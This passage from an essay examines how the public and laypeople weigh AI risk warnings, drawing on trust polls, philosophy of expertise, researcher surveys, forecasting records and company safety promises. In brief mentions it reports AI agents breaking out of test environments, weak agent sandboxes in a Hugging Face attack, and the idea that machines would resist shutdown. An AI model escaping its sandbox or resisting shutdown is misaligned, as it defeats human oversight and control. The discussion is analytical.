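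In Bryson Gillette's survey, the groups most likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety were people who had never used AI (35%), people very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%) and the high scorers (26%). People who already agree with a warning are therefore more likely than average to distrust everyone who might give it.

### Ratings of people nobody knows

Many Americans have no opinion of the AI companies whose leaders' credibility commentators debate. In March and April 2026, 73% had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic to do the right thing, or hadn't heard of it. The figure was 80% for Elon Musk's xAI and 44% for OpenAI. Laughlin concludes that "These are not hardened opinions." *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 registered voters in which awareness of AI companies also differed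 by gender and party. Some apparent differences in trust may therefore be differences in who has heard of the companies.

This casts doubt on the least favorable poll about company heads, the survey of 18- to 34-year-olds in which Huang and Amodei did about equally badly. The broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab ran it in August 2026 and asked about nine executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports that 69% didn't trust Altman, 70% didn't trust Musk and 81% didn't trust Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 19% did trust Karp, 21% trusted the investor Peter Thiel and 24% trusted Amodei.

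Karp's two figures add up to exactly 100%, as do Thiel's (79% and 21%), so the poll very likely didn't let people say they had no opinion. Many of the young people who "didn't trust" Amodei probably didn't know who he was, so their answers may not mean they thought he was a liar.

The ranking doesn't follow what the executives say about danger either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, one of the unworried executives, ranked highest, though only 35% trusted him. Altman, who warns about AI's dangers, and Huang, who ridicules such warnings, were almost level. If young people were rewarding candour about risk or punishing hype, one of those two should have ranked clearly above the other.

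### Age, party and income

Trust has fallen fastest among young adults. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% to 27%. Laughlin's net trust ratings for AI brands (trust minus distrust) were 4 among Gen Z and 18 among millennials, so a poll of everyone aged 18 to 34 combines two quite different groups.

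Young people doubt AI companies, but they are also the most worried about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Fifty-seven percent of those aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

Party affects trust in the companies more than it affects worry about AI. The same survey found almost no difference in perceived risk to society, which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated in the top two points of the scale. But Gallup found that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses with AI, more than any other political group, although that was down from 41% a year earlier. In Laughlin's data, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 7 in April 2026, while Republicans'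 stayed near 18. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that the reputations of AI firms had "all shifted to the right", except for Anthropic's.

In Engagious' small focus groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei worked better on liberals, even though Republicans trust AI companies more. Republicans who trust the companies may see less reason to worry about what they make. This is about the only case in which trust ratings can be compared with reactions to an actual warning, and a prediction based on the ratings would have been wrong.

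Income makes an even bigger difference than party. Americans who earn at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those who earn under $50,000 gave them −22. Higher earners are more likely to own shares and perhaps more likely to benefit from AI at work, so audiences, like the companies, may have a stake in AI.

### Other countries

Distrust of AI companies is far from universal. Laughlin compared net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and found 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Some of the gap probably comes from who answers online surveys. Discussing a different survey, Stanford HAI notes that online samples in emerging economies tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. The ratings are also of a product, so they show that Altman would have a friendlier audience in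 Nigeria than in Canada, but not that Nigerians would believe him about extinction. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative view of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

Trust in the government that would have to respond to a warning also varies by country. Ipsos found that 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across the 30 countries surveyed and a low of 31% in the United States. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%).

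Trust in government probably affects how people respond when company heads such as Altman and Amodei warn of danger and then ask governments to act. A Singaporean who believes the warning has reason to welcome the request, whereas an American who believes it may still expect the government to write bad rules or let the companies write them. Low American support for a particular rule is therefore weak evidence that Americans disbelieve the warning that came with it.

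### Scientists as messengers

Americans prefer researchers to companies, but they rate AI scientists lower than climate scientists and scientists in general, according to a 2025 PNAS Nexus paper by Dror Walter and colleagues. Respondents judged whether scientists are credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct their mistakes, and beneficial to society. AI scientists rated lower mainly on prudence, specifically because people believed that AI research has unintended consequences. Having academics deliver warnings instead of companies may therefore not fully solve the credibility problem.

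How much distrust hurts a warning depends on what listeners hold against the speaker. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless already believes that their work can go wrong, which is most of what Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio is trying to say. Perceived carelessness does much more damage to a reassurance. If Yann LeCun says that good engineering will keep AI safe, a listener who thinks his whole profession is careless has a reason to doubt him. That belief also weakens any proposal that would put AI scientists in charge, such as the Future of Life Institute's idea that developers should wait for a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe.

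The phrase "AI scientist" is also broad. A respondent might picture a professor who studies bias in hiring software or an engineer at OpenAI, and low prudence ratings could mostly reflect views of the engineer. Bryson Gillette's survey separated university researchers from company staff, and respondents preferred the university researchers. Scientists who want to keep that advantage have reason to make their independence clear, since the public may otherwise group them with company staff.

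Walter and his colleagues also found that opinions of AI scientists divided the parties less than opinions of climate scientists did, which should help academics who want to reach both sides. Eom and colleagues agree that AI is not a polarised issue, but found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Their survey also sorted people by how much authority they give science, a measure that combines trust in its findings, deference to scientists in public decisions and belief that it benefits society. Of those who gave it the most authority, 75% supported AI research and 37% expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial to society. Of those who gave it the least, the figures were 50% and 18%. The two groups hardly differed on risk, which 48% and 53% respectively rated in the top two points of the scale. So the people most receptive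 to an academic's warning are also more likely to support AI research and expect it to be beneficial. Academics will find it harder to reassure people, because those who most need reassurance are the least inclined to listen to scientists.

### What AI researchers think of the executives

In 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed just over 200 computer science professors at leading American universities, an audience better informed than the general public. Of these professors, 56% described AI executives' calls for regulation as disingenuous.

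Unlike almost every poll of the public, this question was about sincerity. But it covered only the calls for regulation, so a professor could have believed that Altman truly feared AI and still thought his request for licensing was a ploy. The professors' knowledge of neural networks also doesn't make them experts on a chief executive's motives, although some would have had former students and colleagues at the companies. The result is also dated, because the professors answered before OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have strengthened their suspicion, and before Anthropic paid to support regulation, which might have weakened it.

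Researchers trusted the companies more in an older survey. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences, and they reported the results in 2021. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT, when company heads' warnings about extinction were not yet political events. It also measured trust in organisations to manage AI, not whether respondents believed what those organisations said.

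The best newer data come from Pew, which surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that they were far more hopeful than the public. For example, 73% expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. Yet 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, nearly the same as the public's 59%. Most of the experts weren't pessimistic about AI, so fear of the technology can't be the main reason they doubt the companies.

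About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. People who work for companies may know that their colleagues are careful, or they may find it uncomfortable to think otherwise. Researchers who distrusted the companies may also have stayed at universities for that reason.

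## How a layperson can judge conflicting expert testimony

University researchers trust AI companies less than researchers at private firms do, and laypeople who want to know how dangerous AI is will hear from both. Polls and experiments show whom laypeople tend to believe, and philosophers have asked whom they ought to believe, given that they can't check the technical claims themselves.

### Goldman's evidence and Anderson's checklist

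The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help the novice choose between them:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's criticisms
- how many other experts agree with each side
- how people qualified to judge the experts rate them, which degrees and prizes partly reflect
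- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's reasons for predicting an eclipse can still see whether it happens.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a more detailed checklist in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She ranks expertise from people with no training, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. To judge honesty, she looks for conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also marks down people who avoid peer review, promote crackpot theories on other subjects, or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. The layperson then asks whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

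Anderson applied the checklist to global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use it. But she noted that public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus. If the checklist is that easy, many people either don't use it or use it badly.

An experiment that Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published in 2011 suggests that many laypeople judge credentials badly. The researchers showed about 1,500 American adults the profile of an invented scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Only the scientist's conclusion on climate change, nuclear waste or handguns varied. Readers were much more likely to call him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert when his conclusion suited their political values. AI divides the political parties less than these issues do, but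 a listener who loathes technology companies could make the same mistake.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, accepts that novices can't settle a technical question themselves, because training gives the experts too large an advantage. It questions whether judging the experts instead will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief.

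Another drawback of applying the checklist strictly is that almost everyone fails it. Max Tegmark inflated his own poll, Jensen Huang sells chips, and Sam Altman's public view of extinction has changed with his company's needs. A listener who rejects all three for these reasons may come to believe that no source of knowledge can be trusted, which the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism in a paper for journalists on trust in experts. It seems more sensible to use each test to slightly raise or lower the probability that a claim is true. A failed test then makes the speaker's statement weaker evidence, and the listener still has to ask what other evidence supports it.

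### Following the arguments

Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice can check from those that only specialists can. When experts rely on the second kind, the novice can still notice which of them answer criticisms. This is weak evidence, because a quick, confident speaker can win a debate while being wrong. A 2023 debate in Toronto on AI risk moved audience opinion by only 3 percentage points.

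Sometimes experts end up arguing about something laypeople also understand. In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell argued that machines would resist being switched off, and Yann LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then they mostly disagreed about how careful people would be, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that.

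The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on this disagreement. LeCun says the companies put their agents in badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, well-funded professionals were careless in a way he had thought unlikely. A layperson can see this without understanding how the agents worked, though one accident doesn't show that companies would be as careless with a far more powerful system.

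### What researchers tell surveys

A layperson can find out how many experts agree by looking at surveys of AI researchers. Most of these surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which published its 2024 survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Other surveys have asked different questions. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most and described the answers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Sandle (2026) reported a newer survey about the pace of development in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

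| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023, 2,778 researchers | Probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5%, average 16.2% (among the 1,321 who got this wording) |
| AI Impacts, 2024, 1,580 researchers | Much the same | Over half gave at least 10% |
| UCL, more than 4,000 researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | Mostly things other than existential threat |
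| Reported by Sandle, November 2026 | What should happen to frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |

Anderson asks whether the experts agree. They clearly don't, since individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Campaigners can truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, the median, or at 16%, the average, which is much higher because a minority of respondents are very worried.

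Still, the surveys help a layperson judge confident reassurance. If most researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, Huang's "0%" and LeCun's "preposterous" are minority views, even though Huang was talking only about 2030. Researchers who are optimistic about AI can also worry about it. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

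The UCL result may not contradict the AI Impacts result, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and misinformation a 100% chance could reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. The open question measures what comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts question measures how people respond when someone raises extinction and asks for a number. Neither measures how much thought went into the answer.

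An expert's stated probability may mean less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods discusses the worry that people who rarely use probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Forecast dates also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that researchers' median dates differed by about 69 years depending on whether the question was about machines that match people at their work or about the full automation of labour. The two aren't identical, but it is hard to see how they could be 69 years apart. A layperson can spot an inconsistency like this without technical knowledge, and it is a good reason to treat both the dates and the percentages as rough.

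Sandle's survey asked for a recommendation, which needs a different sort of trust. Researchers know more than the public about what AI systems can do. But whether to slow down also depends on how much one values things like faster medical research or staying ahead of China, and on those questions a researcher's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. Researchers don't seem to favour slowing down more than the public does, since 77% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop.

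### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the profession is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the criticism that the survey leaned towards alarm.

If half of the respondents gave a 10% chance or more, but worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share of worried researchers would be a third. Each worried respondent would represent half as many researchers as each unworried one. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary posted on a forum for effective altruists, thought a twofold gap in response rates implausible, since the largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. On that basis, the commenter guessed that a reported 40% might really be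 30% or 50%.

AI Impacts has several answers to the criticism that its survey overrepresented researchers worried about AI. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and more worried when they did, which would make the survey understate the level of concern.

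Its best answer is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. People with no interest in the subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so it is very unlikely that committed worriers produced the overall median. This is weaker evidence about the "over half" figure for 2024, which depends on how many respondents gave answers above a higher threshold.

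AI Impacts is an interested party, and Grace is prominent among people who worry about AI. She argues that she has no reason to please her funders because money for this work has been easy to find. Her argument addresses financial motives but not her convictions, which could influence the choice of questions just as much. AI Impacts has released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with the code, so others can check some of its work. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people the UCL team contacted responded, so anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results because of who answered should doubt UCL's at least as much.

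### Does company work predict concern?

In 2023, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of extinction risk was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers. This counts against the idea that worry about extinction is mainly a sales pitch that spread from executives to their staff, because industry researchers should then be more worried than academics. But "industry" covers everything from OpenAI to a bank's fraud department, so the comparison could hide a difference at the few companies that issue the warnings.

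For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

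Company researchers may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models. They may also have joined because they already expected it, or they may like to believe that their work will change the world. Interviews can't separate these explanations, and 25 people is a small sample.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company staff, has 1,171 signatures and warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Employees signed under their own names while still working for the companies, which makes them more credible than most petitioners. But executives had already endorsed the idea of pacing AI, so signing probably took little courage. Nobody has reported how many employees read the letter and declined to sign.

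### When agreement adds little

As with the signatures on the pause letter, experts who agree add little if their opinions aren't independent. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Expert Y's agreement with expert X is worth

P(Y agrees, given that X says so and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X says so and the claim is false)

A follower agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the agreement adds no evidence. Most experts fall somewhere between followers and independent judges. Suppose Y copies X half of the time and otherwise judges the evidence alone, reaching X's conclusion 60% of the time if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. If Y always judged independently, the ratio would be 4. With the copying, Y agrees with X 80% of the time if the claim is true and 57.5% if it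 is false, so the ratio is only about 1.4.

In a large survey, a small amount of shared error is enough to remove most of the benefit of asking so many people. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their average answer is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. If 1,580 researchers had errors with a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), they would be worth about ten independent researchers. Surveying 100,000 of them would hardly help.

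AI researchers can easily share errors, because they read the same papers, know the same prominent figures and saw the same chatbots released. Sceptics share influences too, so a student of LeCun's who dismisses the danger adds less evidence than a sceptic with no connection to him. But Goldman's test doesn't require a second expert to reach the conclusion without help. It requires only that the second expert would have noticed if the first expert's argument were bad. If a researcher heard the case for AI risk from Geoffrey Hinton, then tried to refute it and failed, that researcher's agreement is still useful evidence.

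*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of shared sources. It describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Developers train these models on much the same human writing, including writing about this question, so the models' answers amount to far fewer than 241 additional opinions.

### Who is an expert on the danger?

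A layperson can't settle the dispute about AI risk by comparing experts' prizes and positions. Of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed and LeCun isn't. That two-to-one majority means little, because Hinton and Bengio have been friends and colleagues for decades and may not have formed their views independently.

It is also unclear which field's prizes should count. All three men are at the top of Anderson's ranking if the relevant field is machine learning, but many distinguished machine learning researchers are outsiders to the study of how AI systems might escape control. In his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Yet 78% agreed that technical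 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence.

Field suggests that better communication should start with these basic concepts. If sceptics are unconcerned because they are unfamiliar with the main arguments, a listener should give less weight to a sceptic who has never met them, however eminent. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are worried about AI seek out the subject and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the worry silly have no reason to.

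Philosophers of religion are a good example of how strong this kind of selection can be. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments best, but most observers suspect that believers are more likely to choose the specialism, and don't treat the 72% as strong evidence that God exists.

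The AI Impacts data somewhat support the selection explanation, since researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. If thinking about AI risk made people much more worried, those researchers should have given a lower median. However, AI Impacts asked how much researchers had thought about "social impacts", which isn't the same as knowing the technical arguments.

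A fairer test would follow researchers who came to the subject for reasons other than worry. An AI company could record engineers' views before moving them to a safety team, then ask again a year later. If those who hadn't volunteered became more worried, Field's explanation would look more plausible. If they stayed as calm as their old colleagues, a listener could treat the specialists' worry as mostly predating their safety work. Until then, the safest approach is to give more weight to sceptics who can state the main arguments and say what is wrong with them, and to worriers who can state the best objections.

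### Forecasting records

Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked within a few years, so they suit Goldman's preferred test. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

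Todd has long expected rapid progress, so this result supports his view, but he too underestimated the pace on at least one question. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

A different panel gave a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 14 years before that deadline. The first group had given this outcome 2.7 times the probability that the second had (81 ÷ 30), which is a modest reason to trust the first group more on similar questions.

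Todd's results count against dismissing company leaders as salesmen. The leaders had the strongest financial reason to exaggerate AI's progress, yet their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of people with no stake. But they also had advantages unrelated to good judgement, since they could see unreleased models and spend billions of dollars making their forecasts come true.

A good record of predicting AI capabilities is much weaker evidence that someone can predict catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends on the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a disaster. Suppose a listener puts these at 40% and 5% for the next decade, which makes the overall risk 2%. Todd's results might reasonably persuade the listener to raise the first figure to 80%, which would double the overall risk to 4%, but they give no reason to change the 5%. Company leaders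 who foresaw how well AI would do mathematics have shown that they understand AI's progress, but they could still be poor judges of whether people will keep control of it.

The forecasts also amount to only a few separate tests, because progress was faster than expected on nearly everything. A person who always guesses high would have scored well on them, but might also guess too high about disasters.

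In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI's progress on this question, the superforecasters more so. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% less, since they probably hadn't imagined AI as capable as today's, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

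Listeners can now follow groups of forecasters from month to month. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its survey from April and May 2026. A novice has more evidence for judging a forecaster who publicly changes their mind after a miss than a chief executive who never gives a number.

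The most relevant record would be of earlier warnings about harm. Some of these proved right. Researchers had argued for years that AI agents might break out of test environments in pursuit of a task, and in 2026 some did. Other warnings look worse in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI, where both Altman and Dario Amodei then worked, held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and today GPT-2 looks harmless. OpenAI had called the delay a precaution, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction, but it does show that the company's caution in 2019 was a poor guide to actual danger.

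### Kept and broken promises

Company heads also make promises, and outsiders can check some of these sooner than a forecast about the 2030s. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

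Because the scores depend on disclosure, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it said nothing. Silence is easiest to excuse on the security commitment, since a company might not want to describe its defences to thieves, so a low score there is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks. Still, an undisclosed safeguard gives a layperson little evidence, however well it works.

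Other promises were more specific. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence. The following May, people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team responsible had never received anything like that amount. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, partly because competitors weren't bound by anything similar. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, which was close to what it had originally promised.

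A broken promise weakens some of a company's claims more than others. When OpenAI says that its models are under control, the listener is relying on the company to have done the safety work, so its failure to provide the computing power it promised is a good reason for doubt. That failure does little to weaken Altman's claim that the world could lose control of AI. It may even support the claim, because one way to lose control is for companies to skip the safety work they promised.
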